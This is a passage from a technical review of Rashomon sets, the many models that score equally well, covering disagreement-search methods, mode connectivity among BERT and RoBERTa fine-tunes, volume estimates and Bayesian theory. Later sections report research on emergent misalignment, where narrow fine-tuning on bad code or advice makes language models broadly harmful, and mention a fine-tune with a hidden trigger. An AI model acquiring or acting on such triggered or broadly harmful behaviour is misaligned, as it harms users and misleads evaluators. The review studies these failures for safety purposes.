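where Δ(z) is the relative increase in training loss over the original network. Div(z) averages two measures of difference from the original. One is the share of items on which the answers differ, and the other is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. With ε = 0.05, a candidate with 5% more loss than the original keeps 61% of its diversity score, and one with 10% more keeps 14%. Because Δ is squared, a candidate with less loss than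 the original loses just as much.

This penalty only guides the search. To count as a member of the set, a candidate must perform within ε of the original on separate validation data, and Eerlings and colleagues measure disagreement on a third set of data. They tested the method on three image datasets:

- MNIST, with 70,000 handwritten digits, using a three-layer network with 98% accuracy.
- PneumoniaMNIST, with about 5,800 chest X-rays, using a ResNet-50 with 91% test accuracy.
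- CIFAR-10, with 60,000 small photographs, using a VGG-16 with 75% test accuracy.

On MNIST, nearly every candidate was acceptable. On the other two datasets, searches with d = 2 or 4 found acceptable models at every tolerance from 0.01 to 0.05. Searches with d = 8 found them only at tolerances of 0.03 or higher, and searches with d = 16 or more found none. The larger spaces did contain acceptable models that the search missed, since z = 0 is always acceptable and small enough changes to it would be too. Searches that started far from zero also often failed, except on MNIST.

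The method is fast. The table gives the time each method took to produce 162 candidates on the same computer.

| Dataset | Retraining | Dropout | DIVERSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 29 min 39 s | 30 s | 50 s |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 2 h 9 min | 1 min 32 s | 1 min 49 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 h 17 min | 1 min 58 s | 2 min 11 s |

Retraining still produced the most varied models in most comparisons. DIVERSE exceeded it only on discrepancy, where a single very different model is enough for a high score, and only at the looser tolerances on MNIST and the loosest on PneumoniaMNIST. This fits the scoring formula, which rewards each candidate for differing from the original model but not for differing from the other candidates. Such a search could easily find one very different model and then many similar to it.

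DIVERSE did better than dropout on every measure for CIFAR-10 and on all but one for MNIST, but it did worse on PneumoniaMNIST at the stricter tolerances. Dropout had one advantage, because its acceptable models were selected using the same test data as the final measurements.

DIVERSE also had an advantage, because Eerlings and colleagues tried six values of d, five initial step sizes and ten starting points, then reported the combination with the best average results at each tolerance. That is up to 300 combinations per dataset, but the times in the table are for a single search. A developer without a good guess at the settings would have to search for much longer.

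These results reverse the order that Hsu, Li and colleagues found on tabular data, where dropout usually revealed more disagreement than retraining. The larger size of the image networks may explain the change, since larger networks may have more acceptable models far from any one trained model, and methods that stay near that model would miss them. The comparison still supports retraining as the broadest search for networks of this size, if the developer has the resources for it.

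### Training models to disagree

None of these methods directly asks how differently an acceptable model could behave on inputs outside the test. To find out, a developer can collect a set U of such inputs and train a model to disagree with an existing model w₀ on them:

maximise D_U(w, w₀) over w, subject to L(w) ≤ L(w₀) + ε.

D_U is any of the measures of difference described earlier, calculated on U. Nobody needs to know the right answers for U, because the objective only compares the two models. For a release decision, the constraints would be C(w) ≥ c for capability and H(w) ≤ s for harmful responses. In practice, researchers usually add a disagreement term to the training loss and check afterwards whether the resulting model is acceptable.

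*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to look for the model that disagrees most with the first one on new inputs. If at least one of the models that best fit the training data is also right about those inputs, the first model's error on them is no greater than its disagreement with the most different of these models. We can estimate this upper limit without new labels by training a second model to fit the training data and disagree with the first as much as possible on the new inputs.

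In their method, D-BAT, they train the first model, h₁, normally. They then train a second, h₂, to minimise

loss on the training data + α · (agreement with h₁ on U).

Here α sets the weight of the second term. For a yes-or-no question, the agreement on one input is

−log( p₁(no) p₂(yes) + p₁(yes) p₂(no) ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that the models give opposite answers if each draws its answer at random. If both give "yes" a probability of 0.9, this chance is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second model changes its probability to 0.1, the chance rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20. Training both models at once proved unstable, so Pagliardini and colleagues train them one after the other.

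They tested D-BAT on images with two clues to the right answer. In one dataset, each image joins a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck. The digit always matches the vehicle in training, but only the vehicle indicates the right answer in the test. A similar dataset uses coats and dresses instead of vehicles. A third, Camelyon17, contains tissue images from several hospitals, and the task is to detect cancer in images from a new one. The table gives test accuracy for ordinary training and for the better of the two D-BAT models, chosen using validation data.

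| Dataset | Ordinary training | D-BAT, U similar to the test data | D-BAT, U from another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with vehicles | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Digits with clothes | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

On the first two datasets, models trained the ordinary way relied on the digit and did little better than guessing. D-BAT found models that used the other clue, although its success depended on the choice of U. On Office-Home, a set of images of household objects in different visual styles, D-BAT made almost no difference to a single model's accuracy.

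Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed a related method, DivDis, at about the same time. They train one network with several "heads", each of which turns the network's shared features into its own answers. All the heads learn the training labels, but their answers on U should be statistically independent. The objective is

Σᵢ loss(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL( p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y) ).

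The first sum is the heads' loss on the training data. MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers on U. It is zero when one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. The last sum compares the overall mix of each head's answers on U, p(ŷᵢ), with an expected mix, p(y), and prevents a head from giving every input the same answer.

Lee and colleagues use independence rather than disagreement because two models that always give opposite predictions may rely on the same feature. If one head predicts "cow" whenever it detects grass and another predicts "camel" whenever it detects grass, both use only the background. Their mutual information is as high as that of two identical heads. If animals and backgrounds were mixed evenly, a head that used the animal would agree with a head that used the background about half the time, and their mutual information would be zero.

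A DivDis training step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one. Lee and colleagues then label a few of the inputs on which the heads disagree most, 16 by default, and keep the head that gets the most right. They tested this on bird photographs, using training data in which every waterbird appears over water and every land bird over land. On the combination of bird and background where each method did worst, DivDis was 82.4% accurate, compared with 36.0% for training two models independently and choosing the better one in the same way.

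This is strong evidence against relying on new seeds alone when two clues always coincide in training. Both independent models probably learned the background. DivDis had less of an advantage on the same bird task when the training data included some mismatched examples. When researchers could tune each method using labels for both bird and background, DivDis scored 85.6% and a method called JTT scored 86.7%. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, DivDis scored 55.0% and JTT scored 81.1%.

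The choice of U is the main weakness of both methods. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails when it is easier to tell U apart from the training data than to learn a second clue. The second model can then reverse its answers only on inputs that look like U. A language model could probably do this easily if, for example, all the prompts in U had the same unusual format. The resulting model would resemble the fine-tune with a hidden trigger. It would belong to the acceptable set but reveal little about the other ways ordinary fine-tunes might differ.

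The heads in DivDis also share most of the network, so none of them can use a clue that the shared features leave out. D-BAT avoids this by training separate networks, but it needs a full training run for each model. A failed search doesn't provide a bound like the one from clean runs. It may mean that no very different model exists, or only that the optimiser didn't find one.

### Exact enumeration

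For some simple kinds of model, researchers can describe the whole Rashomon set. In ridge regression, as Hsu, Li and colleagues recount, it consists of all weights w that satisfy

(w − w*)ᵀ (XᵀX + λI) (w − w*) ≤ ε,

where X is the table of input data and I is the identity matrix. This is an ellipsoid centred on the best weights w*, and it is longest in the directions that the data constrain least.

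Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, have no such formula, but there are only finitely many of a given size for a fixed list of questions. The TreeFARMS algorithm, by Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), finds every acceptable sparse tree (one with few final branches, or leaves). They proved that large parts of the space of trees contain no acceptable trees, so the algorithm can skip those parts and store everything that remains.

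The algorithm can safely skip trees whose loss is certain to exceed the threshold. Suppose the loss is the error rate plus 0.01 for each leaf, and the threshold is 0.20. A tree with 21 or more leaves has a loss of at least 0.21 even if it makes no errors, so the algorithm doesn't need to examine it. Similarly, if the completed branches of an unfinished tree already make too many errors, no way of finishing it can bring the loss under the threshold, so the algorithm can discard all of its completions together.

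With the complete set of acceptable trees, ambiguity and discrepancy can be calculated exactly for that kind of tree and dataset. Finding the complete set is not feasible for a language model. The rank-16 adapter described earlier contains 131,072 numbers, which have 2^2,097,152 possible settings if each is stored with 16 bits, and there is no known way to rule out most of these settings in advance.

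### Policies that act in an environment

A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation, such as where a robot should move next. Policies are harder to compare than single answers because chance events in the environment can make the same policy succeed on one attempt and fail on another. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) avoids this problem by using environments small enough to analyse exactly.

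The researchers first use Storm, a program that calculates exact probabilities in a formal model of the environment, to find an optimal policy. They record the policy's action in every state and train several neural networks with different seeds to imitate it. For each network, a second program works out every state the policy can reach and the probability of each move between states. If two policies produce the same states and probabilities, they behave identically in that environment.

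Gross and colleagues define a Rashomon set of policies as those that behave identically but differ internally, for example in which inputs most affect their choices. One policy might depend mainly on the fuel level and another on the location. This set is much narrower than the set of all policies with nearly the best reward. It leaves out equally successful policies that take different routes, which would be the closest equivalent to acceptable fine-tunes that answer differently.

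The definition still matters for behaviour on new inputs. It requires policies to behave identically only in the states they can reach in the original environment. A change in the environment can lead a policy into other states, where internal differences may start to affect its actions. Gross and colleagues report that a combination of several policies from the set was more robust to such changes than a single policy. Their exact comparison would be impractical for an agent built on a language model, because each distinct text history would count as a separate state.

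### How far the methods have reached language models

Of these methods, only retraining produced the language-model results in the earlier sections. The papers that introduced dropout sampling, weight perturbation, DIVERSE, D-BAT and DivDis don't test them on a large language model that writes free text, or on low-rank adapters. Lee and colleagues come closest in subject matter. They found that DivDis did better than ordinary training on a version of the sentence-pair dataset MNLI in which a misleading clue always predicts the label, but that task has a short list of possible answers.

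DIVERSE comes closest to being tested on a language model's architecture. Eerlings and colleagues tried it on a small vision transformer, which has the same general design but classifies images. With d = 2, the search took 2 minutes 16 seconds for 162 candidates and found about as much disagreement as it had with VGG-16. They describe the experiment as preliminary and didn't compare the search with retraining or dropout.

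The amount of testing required would be one obstacle to using such a search on a chatbot. Testing an image classifier takes one pass through the network per image, while profiling a chatbot's behaviour takes many sampled replies per prompt. With 240 prompts and 20 replies to each, 162 candidates would have to generate 777,600 replies, and a grader would have to judge all of them.

Errors in the tests are a more serious problem, because a search for extreme models also tends to select models whose scores are wrong. Some candidates will pass the threshold by luck, so the developer would need to use new prompts to retest those that pass. Others may score well because of flaws in the grader. A search for the largest difference in harmfulness could easily select a model like Vishnubhotla and colleagues' Qwen fine-tune, which gave single-letter answers.

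Low-rank adapters might make disagreement training practical. A developer could keep the base model frozen and train a second adapter to disagree with the first on a set of unlabelled prompts, using perhaps two or three times the compute of an ordinary fine-tuning run. Only an experiment could show whether the second adapter would find a different way of handling requests or merely learn to recognise those prompts.

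*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes constraining the Rashomon set during training rather than exploring it, because even a perfectly faithful explanation of a model describes just one arbitrary member of the set.

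## How large is the acceptable region, and is it connected?

Each setting of a model's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the acceptable settings form a region of that space. If the region is connected, a series of small changes could in principle turn any acceptable fine-tune into any other without leaving the region. Methods that stay close to one trained model, such as dropout, will miss the other pieces if there are several. The region's volume indicates how tightly the acceptance threshold constrains the weights.

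### Straight lines between models

Researchers test whether two fine-tuned models lie in the same low-loss area by blending their weights in varying proportions. Kwok and colleagues measured the loss barrier between models, and two models are linearly connected if it is close to zero.

Even if the straight line between two models crosses a high loss barrier, the acceptable region may still be connected, because a curved path might stay inside it. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), the midpoint between two independently trained networks often has a much higher loss than either. Straight low-loss paths usually appear only if the networks shared the early part of their training, or if the units of one have been rearranged to match the other. Curved low-loss paths are far more common, and Kwok and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work suggesting that they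 may join most or all minima. However, *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) proves that in narrow networks the set of zero-loss weights can split into separate parts, and that different optimisers can end up in different parts.

Fine-tunes of one base model share all of their pretraining, so we would expect models on the straight line between two fine-tunes' weights to perform about as well as the fine-tunes themselves. This was generally true in image classification.

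### Two basins among BERT fine-tunes

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) tested linear connectivity in text models. They took the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI and measured the loss at every tenth of the way along the line between each pair. Some pairs were linearly connected, but others had large loss barriers between them.

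Juneja and colleagues grouped the models using a stricter measure, the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any stretch of the line. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points along the line is 0.50, 0.30, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.50. The loss never rises above its value at the endpoints, so the ordinary barrier is zero. But between the second and fourth points it rises from 0.30 to 0.45 and falls back, so the convexity gap is 0.15.

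The convexity gaps, which they calculated only from ordinary MNLI examples, divided the fine-tunes into a large cluster and a small cluster of 12. Average MNLI accuracy was 84.4% in the large cluster and 83.9% in the small one. On the HANS pairs where two sentences share their words but the first does not entail the second, it was 30.1% and 9.6%. Models in the small cluster treated a sentence more or less as an unordered collection of words. Those in the large cluster were more sensitive to grammar, though this led many of them into a different shortcut, which is to assume that a sentence entails any clause it contains. ("If the judge slept, the lawyer left" does not entail "The judge slept".)

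Two other tasks gave weaker versions of the same result. Fine-tunes that judged whether two questions were paraphrases also formed two clusters, but the clusters' average F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) on a test with reordered words differed only slightly, at 0.436 and 0.424. On a grammar task, one of 48 fine-tunes stood apart from the rest and did better than all of them on sentences from new sources, but one model is too few to show a pattern.

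More training did not bring the clusters together. On the paraphrase task, models near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger cluster, while those near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. Juneja and colleagues also checked whether the barriers came from models storing the same function with their units in a different order. This is unlikely, because their matching method found no better order than the existing one.

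A model's cluster is still a limited guide to its behaviour. In the large cluster, HANS accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. If the large cluster contains the other 88 models, the published averages and standard deviations imply that cluster membership accounts for only about 29% of the variance in HANS accuracy, and the rest is between models in the same cluster. Plain distance between weights separated the models about as clearly as the convexity gap did, so measuring barriers may add little to measuring distance.

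Juneja and colleagues easily found a curved path between the two clusters along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant, so the acceptable region is connected in this case. However, behaviour on new inputs, measured by HANS, got much worse partway along the path and then recovered, and the ordinary test did not detect this.

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) similarly found that simple curves, but not straight lines, could join models that relied on different cues. It conjectures that the lack of a straight path is a sign of different internal mechanisms.

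### One region for RoBERTa fine-tunes

A year later, *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models* (2023) reported a much simpler result for RoBERTa-base, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer. The researchers fine-tuned it on 36 classification datasets, using several seeds for each. They then subtracted the base model's weights from those of each fine-tuned model and compared the directions of the differences. Models fine-tuned on the same dataset had similar directions, and a clustering algorithm grouped them by dataset with 98% accuracy. The amount of training data did not explain the groups.

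The researchers then tested the weight space between five models fine-tuned on MNLI. Blends of two models usually had a loss no higher than the originals. Random weighted averages of all five also had a low loss, and in 88% of comparisons it was lower than that of an original model. The low-loss region even extended between models fine-tuned on different tasks, such as MNLI and a film-review dataset, when the researchers averaged the loss over many tasks. Developers already use this by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models.

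When the researchers continued the straight line beyond either fine-tune, the loss rose steeply. They concluded that the region has a flat floor and steep sides, and that fine-tuning tends to stop near its edge. Geometry alone may explain why it stops there. In a ball with 1,000 dimensions, only about 0.004% of the volume lies within 99% of the radius, so nearly every point is close to the surface. RoBERTa-base's weight space has about 120 million dimensions.

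These results contradict those for BERT less directly than they seem to. The RoBERTa experiments left the classifier on top of the network out of the blend and trained a new one for every point tested, which could repair some of the damage from blending. They also measured loss on ordinary test data rather than anything like HANS, so the fine-tunes in the shared region may still have followed different rules.

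### Does longer pretraining make fine-tunes converge?

*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, offers a possible explanation for the difference. It conjectures that when pretraining stops well before the model converges, fine-tuning is path-dependent, meaning that incidental details such as the seed affect the kind of model it produces. With longer pretraining, one set of features would stand out as the most useful for the new task, and every run would use it. The largest language models usually see each piece of text only once and stop far from convergence, so their fine-tunes should differ more, as BERT's do.

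Besides the contrast between BERT and RoBERTa, the post cites *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), which fine-tuned two copies of a model on MNLI from each of several pretraining checkpoints. Blends of the two copies performed better when the checkpoint came from later in pretraining, and after 6,250 steps they performed as well as the copies themselves. The post also notes that OpenAI researchers chose the best of 3 to 10 seeds when they trained reward models for summarisation, which suggests the seed mattered.

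The post's author wrote it in about two hours and says that experiments could test the idea. Several parts of the evidence are weaker than they first appear:

- The post reads Juneja and colleagues' results as showing that RoBERTa fine-tunes are linearly connected. In fact Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters, but convexity gaps of a similar size to BERT's. A line can have a convexity gap without an ordinary barrier, so this is compatible with the shared region found later, but RoBERTa's low-loss region isn't a smooth bowl.
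- BERT and RoBERTa also differ in their training objective and settings, so the length of pretraining may not be what matters.
- The checkpoint experiment used one pair of fine-tunes at a time, as the post itself points out. With two basins in BERT's proportions, 88 to 12, a random pair would share a basin 79% of the time. A run of good results over several checkpoints is harder to put down to luck.
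- Kwok and colleagues' BERT results went the other way on two of their five tasks.
- Sharing a basin does not guarantee similar behaviour, as the variation within BERT's large cluster shows.

The starting point of fine-tuning may matter as much as the length of pretraining. When Juneja and colleagues trained the new classifier alone before training the whole of BERT, the convexity gaps became much smaller and the clusters mostly disappeared. Fine-tuning a chatbot normally keeps the output layer from pretraining, so it doesn't start with a randomly initialised classifier. The barriers between fine-tuned chatbots may therefore be lower than those between BERT classifiers.

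Tests on recent language models are scarce. Kwok and colleagues' experiment with OLMo is probably the closest, and its results are slight evidence against the conjecture. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) covers larger models, but it concerns aligning networks that were pretrained separately, which is a different and harder problem. Chang and colleagues reported a high correlation between the refusal profiles of models from one pretraining run. This would fit a shared region, but two models could refuse the same requests and still have a barrier between them.

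A direct test would be feasible for a mid-sized model. It would involve fine-tuning several checkpoints from a single pretraining run with perhaps 20 seeds each, measuring the barrier between every pair of fine-tuned models, and comparing these barriers with the pairs' differences in behaviour on new inputs.

### The Rashomon ratio and the volume law

The simplest measure of the size of an acceptable set is the Rashomon ratio, the share of all models in the class W that are good enough. If 1,000 of a million possible decision trees meet the threshold, the ratio is 0.001. For models with continuous weights, the ratio compares volumes:

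Rashomon ratio = volume of R(ε) / volume of W.

Measuring the acceptable region as a fraction of weight space requires a limit on the weights, or a probability distribution over them, because the volume of an unlimited weight space is infinite. The fraction depends heavily on that choice, and fractions for different classes, such as rank-16 adapters and full fine-tuning, are not comparable.

How the volume shrinks as the margin gets tighter is often more informative than its size at any one margin. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a general law for small ε:

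V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

V(ε) is the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum, and c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and a smaller λ means the volume shrinks more slowly as ε decreases. The whole number m is the multiplicity of λ, which adds a logarithmic correction when greater than 1.

Two models with two weights each show how different the results can be. Suppose both weights must lie between −1 and 1, a square with an area of 4, and the first model has the loss w₁² + w₂². The loss is at most ε inside a circle of radius √ε, so

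V(ε) = πε,

which gives λ = 1 and m = 1. With d weights and a bowl-shaped loss of this kind, λ is d/2.

Now let the loss be w₁²·w₂². It is zero if either weight is zero, so the best solutions form a cross made up of both axes. The loss is at most ε wherever |w₁w₂| ≤ √ε. Take the quarter of the square in which both weights are positive. If w₁ is below √ε, any value of w₂ is acceptable, which contributes an area of √ε. If w₁ is larger, w₂ can be at most √ε/w₁, and adding up these strips gives √ε · log(1/√ε). The four quarters together have an area of

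V(ε) = 4√ε + 2√ε · log(1/ε).

For very small ε the second term dominates, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The table gives each region's Rashomon ratio, the percentage of the square it covers.

| Margin ε | Loss w₁² + w₂² | Loss w₁²·w₂² | Second region is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% | 42 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% | 714 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% | about 10,000 |

A tighter margin shrinks the circle in both directions but only makes the arms of the cross thinner, not shorter, so the cross loses area much more slowly. The logarithm comes from where the arms meet. Around a point on one arm away from the centre, λ is still 1/2 but m is 1. The volume law can therefore differ between solutions, and the *local* learning coefficient is the exponent near a particular solution.

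Neural networks resemble the second example more than the first. A very small two-layer network might multiply its input by w₁ and then by w₂. If the correct output is always zero, its squared error is proportional to w₁²·w₂², so if either weight is zero, the other has no effect on the error. Large networks have many such redundancies, which keep λ below d/2.

### Estimating the local learning coefficient

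Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues introduced an estimate in 2024 that relies on sampling weights near a solution w*. The sampler repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the loss on a random batch of data, adds random noise, and pulls the weights slightly back towards w*. If this goes on for long enough, and the pull is weak, the sampler visits each setting w with a probability roughly proportional to

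exp( −t · (L(w) − L(w*)) ),

where t sets how strongly it favours low losses. If the volume follows the law with m = 1, the average excess loss of these samples is λ/t. Multiplying by t gives the estimate:

λ̂ = t · (average loss of the samples − L(w*)).

In the circular example, each squared weight averages 1/(2t), so the average excess loss is 1/t and the estimate is 1, the correct value. For a network, if t is 10,000 and the samples' loss averages 0.03 above the loss at w*, the estimate is 10,000 × 0.03 = 300. Researchers usually set t to n/log n, where n is the number of training examples.

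The estimate depends on the sampler's settings. If the pull towards w* is too strong, the samples stay too close to it and the estimate is too low, but if the pull is too weak, they may move into another basin. Large steps distort the sampling, and short runs stop before the average has settled. Training often ends before the loss reaches a minimum, so the sampler can find weights with a lower loss than w*, which can make the estimate negative. The estimate also depends on the data, because a solution can be tightly constrained on mathematics problems and loosely constrained on poetry.

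The value of t matters because λ is the exponent only in the limit of very small margins. In the cross-shaped example, the logarithm would lower the measured exponent from its limit of 0.5 to 0.41 around ε = 0.0001. Comparing the local learning coefficients of two fine-tunes is therefore meaningful only if the researcher used the same data and settings for both.

### Measuring volume directly

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume of the acceptable region, not just how fast it shrinks. They start from a trained network, choose a random direction and search for the distance r at which the network's behaviour has changed by a set amount, usually a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from its original outputs. With n weights, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions.

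Each direction contributes to the average in proportion to the region's extent in that direction, raised to the power of the number of weights. With 10,000 weights, a direction in which the region extends 10% further therefore contributes about 10^414 times as much. A few long directions determine nearly the whole volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose say the plain estimate is, with high probability, millions of orders of magnitude too small. They improve it by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. To find those directions, they use information that the training algorithm Adam has already collected.

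Weighting each point by the probability that the network's random initialisation would produce it keeps the region's volume finite. The volume is then the chance that a randomly initialised network behaves like the trained one before any training. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, this chance is estimated at one in 10^360,000,000. The number is so extreme mostly because the model has so many weights. Making the region 0.1% narrower in every direction would reduce its volume by a factor of more than 10^13,000.

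Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image classifiers with low training loss. They had trained one to do badly on a separate set of images, so it generalised worse. This network had the smaller volume, even when they measured behaviour only on clean training images, where the two networks were indistinguishable. Its volume had been the larger for much of training and fell below the other's only after about 30,000 steps. The result is encouraging for detecting hidden differences between models with equal scores, but it comes from one deliberately damaged network. Juneja and colleagues found that another measure of local shape, the sharpness of the loss around a model, was a poor predictor of HANS accuracy among the BERT fine-tunes.

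The two approaches also imply different shapes for the region. As Scherlis and Belrose tightened the margin for Pythia, the volume shrank with an exponent of about n/2, as it would for a simple bowl. Studies of the local learning coefficient find smaller exponents. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that their use of KL divergence instead of training loss, or their weighting by the initialisation, explains the difference. They acknowledge that nobody knows how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

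### Why volume does not measure variety

The number of different behaviours in the acceptable region can't be determined from its volume, even if the volume is measured perfectly. For example, a network with a single weight w that outputs w times its input has exactly the same acceptable functions as the two-layer example. At a margin of 0.0001, both networks can multiply their input by anything from −0.01 to 0.01. Yet the acceptable set takes up 1% of the single weight's range and 5.6% of the square formed by the two-layer network's weights. The extra volume consists entirely of other weight settings that produce the same functions.

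Real networks have far more of this duplication. The units in a 1,000-unit layer can be ordered in about 10^2,567 equivalent ways, and each correction in a rank-16 adapter can be produced by a 256-dimensional family of weights, all with identical outputs. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes further symmetries in the individual components of transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

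Models that fill a large volume can all share one behaviour, and a dangerous exception can occupy a tiny volume. For example, Scherlis and Belrose measure a region defined to contain only models that behave almost identically on the chosen inputs, so its volume reflects how many ways there are to store one behaviour. Whether training is more likely to find behaviours that occupy more volume is a separate question.

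To measure variety, researchers have to count functions. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) does this for small classifiers by training between 10,000 and a million networks from random starting weights, usually until each classifies all its training examples correctly. It treats two networks as the same function if they give the same yes-or-no answers to a fixed set of test inputs, even if their weights differ, and counts how often each function appears. The count depends on the test inputs, and 100 of them already allow 2^100 patterns of answers. For a chatbot, whose answers are free text and vary from one draw to the next, researchers would also have to decide how similar two behaviour profiles must be to count as the same.

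## Why does training reach one acceptable model rather than another?

Training reaches some kinds of acceptable model in run after run, while others that would fit the same data may hardly ever appear. A well-studied example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a language model broadly harmful. In a 2025 study, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on code with security holes, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored".

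### Narrow and general solutions

A model fine-tuned on bad financial advice could learn to give bad advice about money and otherwise behave as before. It could also learn to behave badly in general. Both would fit the training data, because every example is about money.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared these two solutions in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). They found the general solution much easier to reach, as judged by measures of efficiency and stability, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). If that is right, the outcome depends on how easily training can reach each solution from the base model, as well as on how well each one fits the data.

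Zhang and colleagues suggest that models generalise bad behaviour so broadly because narrow training data contain no examples of where it should stop. They trained low-rank adapters for two instruction-tuned Qwen models with 32 billion weights, then compared the models' activations on each prompt before and after training. They could reconstruct the changes on unrelated test prompts from the 128 main directions of change on training prompts, with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. Fine-tuning evidently changed activations in similar ways on both kinds of prompt, though a shared change need not be harmful.

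The starting model also influences which questions trigger the bad behaviour. Zhang and colleagues used the model's activations on each question before narrow fine-tuning to predict how harmless its answers would be afterwards. These predictions explained 22% to 52% of the variance between questions, depending on the model and data.

Real fine-tunes usually fall between the narrow and general extremes. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built twelve narrow datasets by crossing three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Bad behaviour spread readily between subjects but less readily between tasks, and it was usually most common when the test task matched the training task. Some tasks leave less room for harm. For example, it is hard to write a summary of a mathematical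 passage that is both coherent and dangerous. This can't fully explain the differences between tasks, because the task that showed the most harm changed with the training data.

Good behaviour spreads too. When Askin and colleagues trained the misaligned models further on good examples, almost any one of the twelve combinations brought the misalignment rate close to zero, even if its task differed from that of the bad examples. So broad solutions seem easy to reach for both good and bad behaviour.

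Some of the harm may come from fine-tuning weakening earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most down-voted answers caused more misalignment than the most up-voted, but the up-voted answers also caused some.

### A search with different learning-rate schedules

If a better solution exists, running the same training differently might find it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, which control the size of the training steps over the run. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, with or without restarts, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. They sampled 50 or 100 answers to each test question, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless).

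They wanted a run that had learned the training data at least as well as another run but behaved better elsewhere. Their measure, the Max Score Difference, is

max over pairs of runs A and B with L(A) < L(B) of [ S(A) − S(B) ],

where L is the loss on the training data and S is the average score on the test questions. If run A has a loss of 1.20 and a score of 30, and run B has a loss of 1.25 and a score of 27, this pair gives a difference of 3. A large value would suggest that training had found a different and better kind of solution.

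| Test questions | Number of questions | Average harmlessness score | Max Score Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness benchmark | 24 | 22 | 15.7 |
| | 320 | 22 | 2.1 |
| Ordinary user questions | 24 | 69 | 18.8 |
| | 200 | 68 | 4.1 |
| Questions from the original research on emergent misalignment | 24 | 48 | 17.0 |

The differences are large only on the small sets of questions. The measure uses the most extreme pair of runs, so chance inflates it, and more so when there are fewer questions. Zhang and colleagues concluded that they had found no meaningful alternative solution. Lower training loss generally went with more harmful answers, with a correlation of 0.83 between loss and harmlessness on the original 24 questions.

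None of the runs looks like the narrow solution. A model that gave bad advice only about money should score about as well on other subjects as it did before fine-tuning. Before narrow fine-tuning, a closely related Qwen model averaged between 97 and 100 on each of the 24 original questions. A narrow solution would therefore score around 50 points above the other runs, but the largest gap was 17.

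However, the search was too limited to show that no such solution exists. The reported significance levels imply roughly 33 data points. Even if these were all independent runs, a procedure that produced a narrow solution 8% of the time would have about a 6% chance of producing none in 33. The runs were probably also similar, since they shared a base model, a dataset and a training objective, and the loss curves of cyclic schedules with the same learning rate were nearly identical. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima with the same problem.

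The measure would also miss a narrow solution whose loss was even slightly higher than that of every other run, though such a model could easily belong to a Rashomon set with a small margin. Most importantly, these schedules don't reward a model for behaving well on other subjects. A search for narrow misalignment would have to include that reward in the objective, just as the earlier methods included disagreement between models.

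### What Bayesian theory predicts

Singular learning theory suggests one reason why some solutions might be favoured at equal loss. In Bayesian inference, we start with a prior probability for every setting of the weights and update it on n training examples. Each setting's probability is then proportional to

prior(w) · exp( −n · L(w) ),

where L(w) is the average loss per example. A setting whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum loses nearly all its probability. The total probability around a solution, its posterior mass, therefore depends on the volume of weights within about 1/n of its loss. By the volume law in the previous section, that volume shrinks roughly as n^(−λ), where λ is the local learning coefficient.

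For two solutions A and B, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give the resulting comparison, leaving out smaller terms:

log( mass of A / mass of B ) ≈ n · (L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) · log n.

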